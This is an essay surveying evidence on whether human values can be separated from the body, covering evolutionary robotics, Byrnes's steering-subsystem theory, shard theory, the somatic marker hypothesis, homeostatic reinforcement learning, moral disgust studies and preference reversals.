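The rule works because of how this robot moves. It turns right until its left sensor detects the lamp, then approaches as the lamp passes in and out of its right sensor's view. When it arrives, it circles anticlockwise with the lamp always on its left. So when only the left sensor detects light, the robot has usually arrived. When a new lamp happened to appear on its left, the signal stayed fairly high even though the lamp was far away.

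Next, Rohde and Di Paolo let the signal guide learning, as a value system is supposed to do. They left the part that produced the signal unchanged and let the program alter the three connections that controlled the robot's steering. The program now kept whichever changes produced the highest signal. The robot soon got worse at seeking light, and after 50 rounds it was avoiding the lamp, moving around it in a large circle.

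If the original robot spends a quarter of its time searching, a quarter approaching and half circling the lamp, its average signal is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.525. A robot that stays far away but always keeps the lamp on its left averages 0.8. As the steering changed, light on the left stopped being a sign of success, but the signal still rewarded it. The researchers call this *semantic drift*, because the signal's meaning changed as the robot learned from it.

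The experiment shows that a signal can track success closely and still be useless as a guide to learning, but it doesn't show that real value systems drift. The program had selected this signal for accuracy in a robot that moved in one particular way, not for its effects on learning. Natural selection would presumably remove a signal that taught animals to avoid food. An animal may also have a more direct measure of success than the robot had, such as the sugar in its blood. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that value systems can work in robots with a narrow, fixed range of behaviour, but they ask what could keep a signal's meaning fixed in a living body that is always changing.

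The result matters more for anyone who hopes to copy values. The three neurons that produce the signal are easy to find, so in one sense the robot's values are a separate part of its mechanism. But if those neurons were moved into a mirror-image robot, which turns left to search and circles with the lamp on its right, the signal would be about 0.5 on the way to the lamp and fall to about 0 on arrival. Whoever moved them would also have to copy the original robot's way of getting around, or know enough about it to translate the signal.

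In a further version, the neuron that produced the signal could affect the rest of the network. In some of the resulting robots, light seeking depended on that neuron, but only because it passed on an inverted copy of what the right sensor detected, which helped with steering. An observer who recorded the neuron would see its activity rise with success, and might find that silencing it disrupted the behaviour. Both findings would suggest a value signal, though the neuron was part of the steering. Ballesta and colleagues' juice experiments are harder to explain this way, because the researchers predicted which juice a weak current would make the monkeys more likely to choose, not just that it would disrupt their choices.

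### A robot that recovered without a value signal

Di Paolo had already built a robot that relearned how to find lamps without a separate signal of how well it was doing. According to *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, whenever the activity of one of the robot's neurons left a set range, that neuron's connections changed until its activity came back. The idea came from the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who held that an animal adapts by reorganising itself whenever some vital quantity, such as the oxygen in its blood, goes out of bounds. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select robots that approached lamps and kept their neurons within range while doing so.

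He then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened while the robots were evolving. At first the robots could no longer approach lamps. In most cases their neurons also went out of range, so the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached lamps again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

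Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that light has positive value for such a robot even though no part of it represents light as good. Evolution had linked steady neurons to successful light seeking, so the connections tended to settle only when the robot was finding lamps again. An observer could still describe the robot's goal separately from the robot, but nobody could remove the goal by removing a component.

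The robot still depends on standards it did not learn. Each neuron has an inborn target range, and the experimenter's scoring made lamps worth approaching. The neurons' standard is spread through the network and concerns their own activity, so it is very different from a module that recognises success, but a critic could fairly describe it as a value system in many small pieces. The robot also falls short of the enactivists' own definition, because it has no process that it must keep going to avoid death. Di Paolo and colleagues present it only as a first step towards a model of an organism that makes sense of its world.

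A later model suggests that reading values from such a system would be difficult even if one knew what to look for. In *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010) swapped a robot's sensors back and forth every 250 seconds for 15,000 seconds. Di Paolo had selected robots only for how they did with normal vision, but this team selected for the ability to adapt. The best robot learned to reach the light with its sensors either way round. As it learned, the activity pattern of its three neurons under normal vision also changed, even though the robot had approached the light well with normal vision from the start. A researcher who had learned to recognise "approaching the light" from the earlier pattern would have had to learn a new one, though the robot's goal was the same.

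### How inborn drives could attach to learned ideas

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a more recent theory that keeps Edelman's idea of an inborn teacher but explains more about how it deals with what an animal learns later. He divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the striatum, starts out with almost no useful knowledge. Over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, follows rules that evolution has largely fixed. It controls reflexes and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

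The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk that these rewards can't simply be for survival or reproduction, because an animal that had to die to learn what to avoid would learn too late. Animals therefore evolved rewards for things that usually help them survive and reproduce, such as food, warmth, play, exploration and company. These rewards differ between species. A beaver may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns.

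Most of what people care about is far too complicated for the steering subsystem to represent. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and the unpleasantness would come largely from his steering subsystem. But that subsystem has no concept of a scientist, and evolution could not have determined in advance which of his neurons would represent one.

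Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls *Thought Assessors*. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem from the activity of neurons in the learning subsystem. The birthday guest could have begun to learn her manners this way. At four, she grabs the last slice, and her father scowls. Her steering subsystem, which has its own crude vision for faces and threats, reacts with distress. A Thought Assessor that predicts distress receives input from many neurons, including some that represent the last slice and some that represent the colour of the plates. After a few such parties, it gives more weight to the neurons for the last slice, because they helped predict her distress, and less to those for the plates' colour. Eventually, just thinking of taking the last slice makes it predict distress, and the steering subsystem responds by making the thought unpleasant.

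Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. He thinks the steering subsystem makes a baby laugh when the subsystem detects slight signs of danger but no serious threat, as in tickling or peekaboo. As the baby grows up, a Thought Assessor learns to predict this reaction in more abstract situations, including jokes and awkward conversations. Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, and others predict reactions such as crying or goosebumps.

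This arrangement should resist the drift that ruined Rohde and Di Paolo's robot. A Thought Assessor's output depends on context, as the robot's signal did, but the steering subsystem keeps correcting it, whereas nothing corrected the robot's signal. If people stopped scowling at guests who took the last slice, for example, the prediction of distress should weaken. The correction can still be wrong, because it relies on an inborn rule that can respond to the wrong thing, as the bacterium's does to saccharin.

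Marblestone calls the theory far from validated in its details, but describes several findings that fit it. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the cell types in the mouse brain are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect evolution to have put a complicated set of drives. This is rather weak support, because those regions also control functions such as breathing and hormones, which might need many cell types anyway. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This is closer to what Byrnes predicts, because it suggests that a brain can use many teaching signals at once, not just one reward.

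Songbirds provide the most interesting evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So a reward can depend on a standard that is partly learned. The bird may inherit a drive to copy its elders, but it learns the song from a particular tutor, so a perfect copy of its inborn drives would not contain the song.

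The guest's values would be divided in the same way. If Byrnes is right, the brain has a distinct part that provides basic drives, and Di Paolo and colleagues were too quick to dismiss the idea. But other people, including her host, have much the same drives, so reading those drives would show little about what sets her apart. Her politeness depends on how they connect to her own concepts of slices, parties and other people, so anyone copying it would need the concepts too.

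### Are most human values made of words?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who works with a similar picture of the brain, gives learned concepts a larger role. He thinks human values are mostly ideas that people acquire from their culture through language, and are only loosely connected to inborn drives. He says this is speculative and probably wrong in many details.

On his account, a child's cortex learns to predict what people say, much as a language model does. People talk constantly about what is fair, rude or brave, so she forms clear concepts of these things, just as she does of chairs. This gives her the concept of politeness but not yet any wish to be polite. A second system then learns to associate some of these concepts with reward, helped by praise, blame and the other words people tend to use when talking about them. Finally, she develops habits of thought that put the values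 into practice, such as asking herself what a considerate person would do.

Millidge thinks these learned values matter most when people are comfortable. A starving person has a strong inborn signal to follow, but someone who is warm and well fed gets much less guidance from her drives. She relies instead on her idea of what a person in her position should do, which comes largely from the people around her.

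The theory explains why opinions with no logical connection often go together. If a woman approves of one policy and keeps hearing it mentioned alongside another, she comes to associate the two, and some of her approval spreads to the second. The theory also allows the three systems to conflict. Someone may give up an ideology but go on judging people by its standards out of habit. Their concepts, feelings and habits would then each indicate different values.

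On Millidge's account, values seem fairly separable from human minds, since people already pass them on in words. The account is most plausible for values such as fairness, which people often discuss, and less convincing for attachment to a parent, which infants show before they can talk. It also implies that understanding a word like "polite" is only part of having the value. A machine could learn the concept from the same conversations as a child without gaining any tendency to act on it, which is why Millidge regards connecting a machine's concepts to its motives as the harder task.

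### Can people inherit values they have to learn?

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner drew on Byrnes's ideas for *shard theory*, in which a person's values are many separate influences on her decisions, or "shards", each formed by past rewards. They argued that genes can't directly produce most of these values. For example, the concept of death probably doesn't form at the same place in every brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects it and triggers fear. Genes can only set up simpler reactions, from which most people learn to fear death.

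The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that many human values are partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the variation in them between people. He argued that genes can influence a concept by altering how the brain develops, without first having to locate that concept in an adult brain, and that the variants that lead to useful behaviour spread. He also thought the argument proved too much, since genes build hands and immune systems even though nobody can trace in detail how they do it.

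Turner replied that he agreed evolution had shaped people to avoid death, but was asking how a developing brain comes to avoid it. Babies are born with a blink reflex but not with an abstract fear of dying, and a desire for banknotes must depend even more on learning. Miller accepted that they agreed on most points.

Evidence of heritability can't settle the remaining disagreement. Suppose some children inherit a stronger reaction to other people's approval. Identical twins raised in different homes might then both become unusually polite, though one learned to leave the last slice and the other learned never to refuse it. A study of such twins would find that politeness was partly heritable, even though both had learned all their manners. Someone who read the twins' genes might predict that they would care about manners, but not which manners they would learn.

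### Values that don't help anyone survive

Smoking is an obvious problem for a theory that bases value on an organism's survival. Di Paolo and colleagues say that metabolism may help to explain how addiction works, but that smoking isn't about survival in the way that breathing is. They therefore reject the view, which they attribute to Andreas Weber, that all of an organism's values derive from its metabolism. They suggest that other self-sustaining processes can also generate values, including processes in the nervous system and in social life. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits might be among these processes. If they are, cigarettes could be good for a smoking habit even though they harm the smoker's body. The habit seems to qualify because each cigarette relieves one craving and helps to bring on the next, and the habit tends to fade if the smoker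 stops.

It is still unclear what the *smoker* values. She may want to quit, and her picture of herself as someone who will soon quit may be as persistent as the habit. The theory can assign a value to cigarettes for each of these processes, but it doesn't determine which of these values is hers. Di Paolo and colleagues admit that they don't know how the different kinds of value combine in a single self. Anyone who wanted to help her would need a normative assumption to choose between them, as with the late slice of cake.

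Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, judge behaviour less by survival than by how well a creature's goals and skills fit together. They discuss a well-known mistake in which an infant finds a toy several times in one hiding place, watches someone put it in another, and still reaches for the first. On their account, this is a mistake because her way of reaching clashes with her goal of getting the toy, whatever evolution may have designed her to do. The reluctant smoker's habit similarly clashes with her other goals. But a contented smoker whose habit fits everything else she wants would be making no mistake on this account, though many doctors would say she was. If what counts as a mistake depends on how all of someone's goals fit together, it is hard to assess one goal without knowing the others.

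Self-sacrifice is harder for enactivists to explain. Suppose a father goes into a burning house to save his daughter, expecting to die. An enactivist could say that he is preserving his identity as a father, which he would lose if he stayed outside, but his death would end that identity too. Or the enactivist could say that he is sustaining his family, which will outlive him, but the theory would still have to explain why the rescue matters to him as well as to the family. Enactivists could also end up explaining any act by naming some identity that it supports. To avoid this, they would need evidence, independent of the act, that the identity sustains itself. Such evidence exists for many habits, which fade when people stop practising them, but it would be harder to find for fatherhood.

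Some values have nothing to do with the survival of the person who holds them or of anyone close to her. A dying woman might leave her money to protect a deep-sea coral reef that nobody will ever visit. The bequest may fit her idea of herself as a conservationist, but she cares about the coral itself, and would refuse a pill that kept her sense of herself intact while the reef died. Enactivists can reply that their theory explains how anything comes to matter to a living creature, and doesn't limit what people go on to care about. That defence is reasonable, but it weakens the case against separating values from the lives that produced them. The woman's trustees can still protect the reef after she dies, when the activity that made it matter to her has stopped.

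## How much do a person's values depend on the body?

A person's body could matter to her values in several ways, and each calls for different evidence. It may shape her values while she acquires them. For example, getting hurt may teach a child that hurting others is bad. The best test is to study people whose bodies have been unusual since birth. The body may also change what she wants from moment to moment, as hunger makes cake more tempting. Experimenters can test this by altering people's bodies and watching what they choose, but a change in their choices would show only that the body is one cause of them. The strongest claim is that nobody could value anything without a body, because bodily feeling is part of what caring about something is. Someone who had lost her bodily feelings and still cared about her friends would be evidence against it.

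A copy of a person's values would need a body or a substitute for one if bodily feeling is part of valuing, but not if the body matters only while the person acquires those values.

### Gut feelings and card games

The best-known theory of how the body guides decisions began with patients such as Elliot, who lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex to a brain tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that he still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and social knowledge, but couldn't plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends and business partners. He and similar patients also reacted less to emotional pictures and events. The neurologist Antonio Damasio concluded that they made bad decisions because they had lost a kind of feeling.

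Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis* is that when someone considers an option, her body reacts in a way that reflects how similar options turned out before. Her stomach may tighten or her palms may sweat. The brain registers the reaction and uses it to rule out bad options before she reasons about the rest. Sometimes the brain simulates the reaction without involving the body, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop. Damasio's *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* describes the ventromedial region as critical to this process. If he is right, the birthday guest may leave the last slice partly because the thought of taking it gives her a slight pang. Without the pang, she could take the slice despite knowing the rules of politeness as well as Elliot did.

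Damasio's colleagues, led by Antoine Bechara, tested the idea with the *Iowa gambling task*. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the original payoffs:

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result after ten cards |
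|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In the first study, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage went on preferring A and B. In a second study, the researchers measured players' sweating by how well their skin conducted electricity. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck than from a good one. The patients sweated after wins and losses but not before drawing. In a third study, the researchers stopped the game every ten cards to ask what the players understood. Healthy players sweated before bad choices, and began to avoid them, before they could explain what was wrong with the decks. Half of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose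 badly.

Dunn and colleagues doubt that these results show bodily reactions guiding choices. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more detailed questions, players nearly always knew enough about the decks to explain their good choices, so the sweating could be a result of what they knew. It may also be a reaction to the size of the stakes rather than to a bad deck. When another team gave the good decks the larger wins and losses in 2002, players still preferred the good decks but sweated more before drawing from them. In a study of 96 students, only the best-performing third sweated more before bad choices, though the middle third also learned to choose well.

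The patients' poor play also has a simpler explanation. Decks A and B look better at first because their big losses come later, so to do well a player has to give up an early preference for them. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the opening cards to remove the bad decks' early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people. This seems to be the most damaging result for the original interpretation, because the patients could do the rest of the task with whatever feelings they had left.

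*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* explains that Damasio's defenders consider none of these criticisms fatal and say the theory never required the markers to be unconscious. This reply addresses Maia and McClelland's criticism better than the doubts about cause and effect. Duplessis et al. (2025) cite a meta-analysis in which anticipatory sweating had a small to moderate influence on how well people played, but note that even proponents regard the shortage of causal evidence as the theory's weakest point. The sweating is also hard to interpret. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports two experiments with similar games. In the first, players' skin conductance rose more after losses, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for how far the game had progressed. In the second, it rose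 more after gains.

Even if the hypothesis is entirely correct, it shows less about values than it might seem to. The experimenter tells everyone to win as much money as possible, so the task measures how people find out which deck pays, not what they care about. If sweaty palms help, they help people plan how to reach a goal they were given. Elliot's life is more relevant because nobody set his goals for him, but when he kept choosing bad business partners, he may have wanted the same things as before and been worse at getting them.

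### Reward as a return to balance

A different theory puts the body into the reward function itself. Computer models of learning usually assume that an animal seeks reward, without explaining why food is rewarding or why it is more so to a hungry animal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by what an outcome does for the body. Each vital quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a *set point*, the level the body tries to maintain. An animal's *drive* measures how far it is from all its set points together:

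*D* = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

Here *h*₁ is the current level of the first quantity, *h*₁\* is its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how sharply drive grows with distance. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose a glass of water raises someone's water level by 2 units, and water is her only need. If *n* and *m* are both 1, her drive is the distance between her water level and its set point. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, her drive is the square of that distance.

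| Shortage before drinking | Reward if drive is distance | Reward if drive is distance squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 25 − 9 = 16 |
| 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

The last column behaves more like real thirst, since the same glass is worth more to a thirstier person. In both columns, drinking with no shortage is unpleasant. In the second version, one need can also reduce the value of meeting another. If the woman who is 3 units short of water is also 4 units short of food, drinking lowers her drive only from about 18.4 to 16.0, so the glass is worth about 2.3 instead of 8. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to the fact that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach.

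They prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, if it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, an animal that wanders 5 units away from a set point loses 5 units of reward and gains 5 when it comes back, so the detour doesn't change its total reward, however dangerous it is. If each later reward counts for only 90% as much, coming back gains 4.5, and the detour loses 0.5 overall. In this model, removing discounting entirely would leave an agent with no reason to stay alive along the way. That is a reason not to correct for all discounting as a bias, even though Evans and colleagues treated it as part of the planner. The proof works for many forms of discounting, so it doesn't settle whether the steep kind that leads people into donut stores is a mistake.

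The model can also explain why animals act before they need anything. In one experiment, animals received a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days their temperature fell less and less, because they had learned to warm themselves at the signal. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol and became too warm. Someone who saw only that day might conclude that the animals liked being hot. To infer the animals' goal, an observer would need to know both their set point and what they expected.

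Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal estimates a food's benefit from taste and smell, because it can't wait for digestion before learning from a meal. This would explain why thirsty animals in another experiment learned to press a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nutritious but isn't. So even in a theory based on the body's needs, what an animal pursues depends on its brain's estimate of what will meet those needs.

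Some foods tempt people even when they don't need to eat. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, *T*, to the reward for very tasty food, and their simulated eaters then settle above the set point. The bonus matches observed behavior, but it weakens the theory as an explanation of why things are rewarding. With a large enough *T*, the formula could describe even the dying woman's concern for her coral reef, but the set points would explain none of that concern. The model is most convincing for needs that researchers can measure. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the craving for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating over long periods.

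In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, things can become rewarding through learning, as money does because it leads to food. A child might come to like honesty in a similar way if it brought her comfort. But an adult whose bodily needs are all met still minds being lied to. Even if her concern for honesty began as a way of meeting those needs, it no longer rises and falls with them as her thirst does.

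For simple needs, the theory supports the idea that values can be separated from bodies, because it expresses a bodily want as a few numbers that someone could write down. But a machine would also need current data on the person's body, because a record that she values water at 16 would be wrong as soon as she drank some.

### Drugs that change what people pursue

Changing the brain's chemistry can alter what people pursue, sometimes drastically. Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain's own dopamine, help people with Parkinson's disease move. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that they had assessed 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada for binge eating and compulsive gambling, shopping and sexual behaviour. They found at least one of these in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of those who weren't. About 5% of all patients had a gambling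 problem.

The patients weren't assigned to drugs at random, so age or the illness itself could explain some of the difference. But doctors have also described patients who began to gamble within months of starting an agonist and stopped after coming off it, which makes it hard to doubt that the drug was responsible. Opioids have a milder effect on eating. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which drugs that block opioids made tasty food less pleasant to people, and made animals give up sooner when each portion took more work than the last. Drugs that imitate opioids made the animals keep going longer.

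It is less clear that the gambler's *values* have changed. Suppose a retired teacher who never gambled starts an agonist and loses her savings at a casino. She might hate what she is doing, in which case the drug seems to have overridden her planner. Or she might say that she has finally learned to enjoy herself. If she is horrified when the drug wears off, her family will probably say that the gambling was never really her, but they wouldn't say that about a depressed woman whose medication revived her interest in her friends. A drug changed both women, so calling one change a distortion and the other a recovery requires a normative assumption about which state reveals the person's values.

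These drugs are also weak evidence about whether values depend on the body beyond the brain. Agonists act on circuits that learn from rewards, and they could presumably have the same effect without changing the stomach or the skin. Someone who thinks that values are patterns of brain activity should expect chemicals that alter those patterns to alter values.

### Does disgust make people harsher judges?

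Moral judgement is a better test, because it concerns values in the broad sense. If disapproval of cheating is partly a feeling of disgust, then disgust from an unrelated source, such as a foul smell, might make cheating seem worse. Several early experiments found this effect, and psychologists often cited them as evidence that moral views depend on bodily feelings.

In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of 50 such studies, published and unpublished. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted person about 53% of the time. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01, which is practically zero.

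Disgust had seemed to affect moral judgment most when it came from tastes or smells, so experiments using them were the most likely to support the theory. In a 2011 experiment with 57 people, those who drank something bitter judged wrongdoing more harshly than those who drank water or something sweet. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported in 2020 that 11 research teams had repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in all and had not reproduced the effect.

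*Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* reports that unrelated disgust interferes with choices in the Iowa gambling task, where players are unsure what to do. People judging a story about theft, by contrast, usually already know what they think, which may be why disgust from a bitter drink doesn't change their judgment.

The failed experiments rule out the simple view that moral judgements rise and fall with the state of the stomach. They don't test whether disgust at an act itself contributes to a person's disapproval of that act, or whether disgust helped to form her moral views in childhood. But they suggest that someone who wanted to record her moral values wouldn't need to monitor her stomach while asking about them.

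### Losing the signals

If values depend on constant bodily feeling, they should weaken in people who lose it. The clearest test so far involved six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling functions like heart rate and sweating. Their bodies can't produce many of the reactions that Damasio's theory relies on, so if his theory is right, they should do badly at the Iowa gambling task. Dunn and colleagues report that the patients did better than healthy people. A study this small could easily miss a real deficit, but that wouldn't explain why the patients did better.

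People with spinal injuries at the sixth neck vertebra, which cut off much of the feeling from the body below, also played as well as others. By contrast, 20 people with nerve damage that reduces signals from the body did slightly worse than healthy people, but by 2006 that result had appeared only in conference abstracts. Another team studied people with epilepsy who had implanted stimulators of the vagus nerve, a main route from the internal organs to the brain, and secretly switched the stimulators on while they played. With the current on, the players began with the bad decks and moved to the good ones, whereas with it off they began with the good decks and moved away from them. This is weak support for the theory, because their overall results did not differ.

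Damasio's supporters can explain every failed test of his theory. Patients with autonomic failure could still feel their muscles, and those with spinal injuries still got signals from their faces, hormones and vagus nerve. People who have lived with an injury for years may also have learned to rely on the as-if loop, in which the brain simulates the missing reactions. Dunn and colleagues object that a test would then have to block every route from the body to the brain and switch off the simulation, which nobody could do. They also cite brain scans of 15 people with autonomic failure, which showed less tissue than normal in two regions that represent the state of the body. If the as-if loop uses those regions, it may have been damaged in these people too.

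Appealing to the as-if loop greatly weakens the case that values depend on the body. If a brain can replace the body's reactions with its own simulation of them, then decisions depend on a model of the body rather than the body itself. A copy of someone's values might have to include that model, but it wouldn't need the body. Whether a computer model of a whole brain would need a simulated body is a separate question.

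These tests all used a card game, so they show little about whether the patients still loved their families. Patients' reports of their own feelings are more relevant but conflict. In a 1966 study, George Hohmann found that people with spinal injuries described their emotions as less intense than before. Some later studies found the same, but a 2004 study did not. Even if Hohmann was right, someone whose anger has become milder may still object to injustice as firmly as before.

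*Locked-in syndrome*, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, leaves a person awake and able to think but paralysed except for the eyes. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid as an assistant read out letters. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with the syndrome. Of the 65 whose answers they could analyse, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Only 7% of respondents wished for euthanasia. The unhappy ones were more often dissatisfied with how little they could get about or take part in leisure activities. Many members didn't reply, and those who did may have been doing better than the rest. Even so, the respondents' concern for things like leisure shows that people can still have values when they can barely move.

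This is strong evidence that people can keep their values after losing the ability to act on them through their own movements. It doesn't show that values survive without bodily feeling, because many people with the syndrome can still feel their bodies. Nor does it show that someone could acquire values without ever having moved, because people with the syndrome, like most people with autonomic failure or spinal injuries, grew up with ordinary bodies.

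People born unable to feel pain offer a partial test of how much values depend on the body. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared 12 such people with other volunteers. The 12 recognised pain in people's faces about as well as the others did, but when they saw or read about an injury without seeing the victim's reaction, they tended to judge it less painful. They seem to have learned that pain is bad for others without feeling it themselves, though they had more trouble recognising when it was likely to occur. Bodily experience may therefore be one way to acquire a concern for others' pain, and conversation and observation may be others. But these people could still feel touch, hunger and comfort, so the study can't show whether someone with no bodily feeling at all could acquire the same concern. No such person is known, since even an isolated brain would depend on blood, hormones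 and warmth.

### Does the body have values of its own?

Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who criticised shard theory, argues that the body has values that the brain doesn't know about, as well as influencing what a person cares about. He reasons that a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a house warm without feeling anything, so the mechanisms that regulate blood sugar or destroy cancer cells have goals too. People had these mechanisms long before anyone discovered them. Asking people what they want, or watching what they choose, would therefore miss most of what their bodies are trying to do.

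His examples show why this could matter in practice. A teenager with anorexia may insist that she shouldn't eat, even though her heart is close to failing. A woman training for a jujitsu competition may tell a robot sparring partner to attack as hard as it can, even though a full-strength armlock would break her elbow. Miller thinks a machine that helps people should take account of the body's goals in such cases, and that it would have to learn them from biology and medicine.

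Dobson, a commenter on Miller's essay, replied that a thermostat doesn't understand its goals, and that the body's goals matter only because the body affects a person's experience. Miller answered a related worry, that people merely project purposes onto living things. He argued that evolution shaped the immune system to fight infection, so its purpose is "not just in the mind of the beholder".

Miller is right that biological functions are facts, but that doesn't make them values. A woman's ovaries go on preparing for pregnancy every month even if she has decided not to have children. If her body's goals were among her values, a machine that served her would have some reason to help her ovaries against her decision. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the natural explanation is that she doesn't care about what her ovaries are for. Miller himself thinks people may want a machine to put the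 brain first when someone refuses treatment for a terminal illness or risks her life to save others. People can't identify these cases from the body's functions, and in practice they appeal to what the patient or rescuer cares about.

The anorexic teenager is a harder case, because what she says she wants could kill her. But one can object to her fasting without counting what her heart needs among her values, because she probably also wants to see her friends and finish school, and starvation is distorting how she thinks about food. If she wanted neither, her doctors might still feed her, but they would be acting on their own view of what is good for her.

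Most of Miller's other examples concern facts a machine would need to serve values people already have. The jujitsu fighter can want her elbow intact without knowing how much force it can take. The robot needs to know this and could learn it from a medical textbook, but only she can tell it whether winning the competition is worth a sprain.

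## Do people have stable values, or make them up when asked?

A robot that asks the jujitsu fighter whether winning is worth a sprain assumes that she already has an answer. She may have decided years ago, or she may never have compared the two until the robot asked. In that case she would make up an answer on the spot, and it might have been different if the robot had asked how much she would pay to avoid the sprain.

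The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often build a preference while answering, from whatever the question draws their attention to. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic expects this mainly when a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He quotes a comparison of three views of value to three baseball umpires. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If the third view is right, a survey can't record a value that existed before the question was asked.

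### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best evidence for the theory comes from pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safer bet pays $3.95 and the riskier one $3.94.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between a safer and a riskier bet in each of six pairs. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each bet. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

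No single ranking can produce both answers. Suppose a woman chooses the safer of two bets, then prices it at $3.80 and the riskier one at $6. If she ranks bets and sums of money together, each price is the sum she ranks equal to the bet. Since she ranks $6 above $3.80, she must also rank the riskier bet above the safer one, yet she chose the safer one. If she trades at those prices, someone can sell her the riskier bet for $6, let her swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.80, leaving her with no bet and $2.20 less.

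In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, 42.5% of the students' answers combined choosing the safer bet with putting a higher price on the riskier one, and only 3.1% showed the opposite pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether people could have one ranking and sometimes make mistakes, but the version of this idea that came closest to fitting their data implied that the two patterns would be equally common.

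They explain that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, here $16, and don't lower it enough. People who choose have no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more. In a second experiment with 49 pairs, the size of the possible win affected prices but not choices, while the size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices. Slovic describes a later study that used prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which don't give people a dollar figure to start from. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, which supports the explanation but leaves many reversals unexplained.

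Economists were reluctant to accept the result. David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit it. They checked 13 possible flaws, including that the original experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted.

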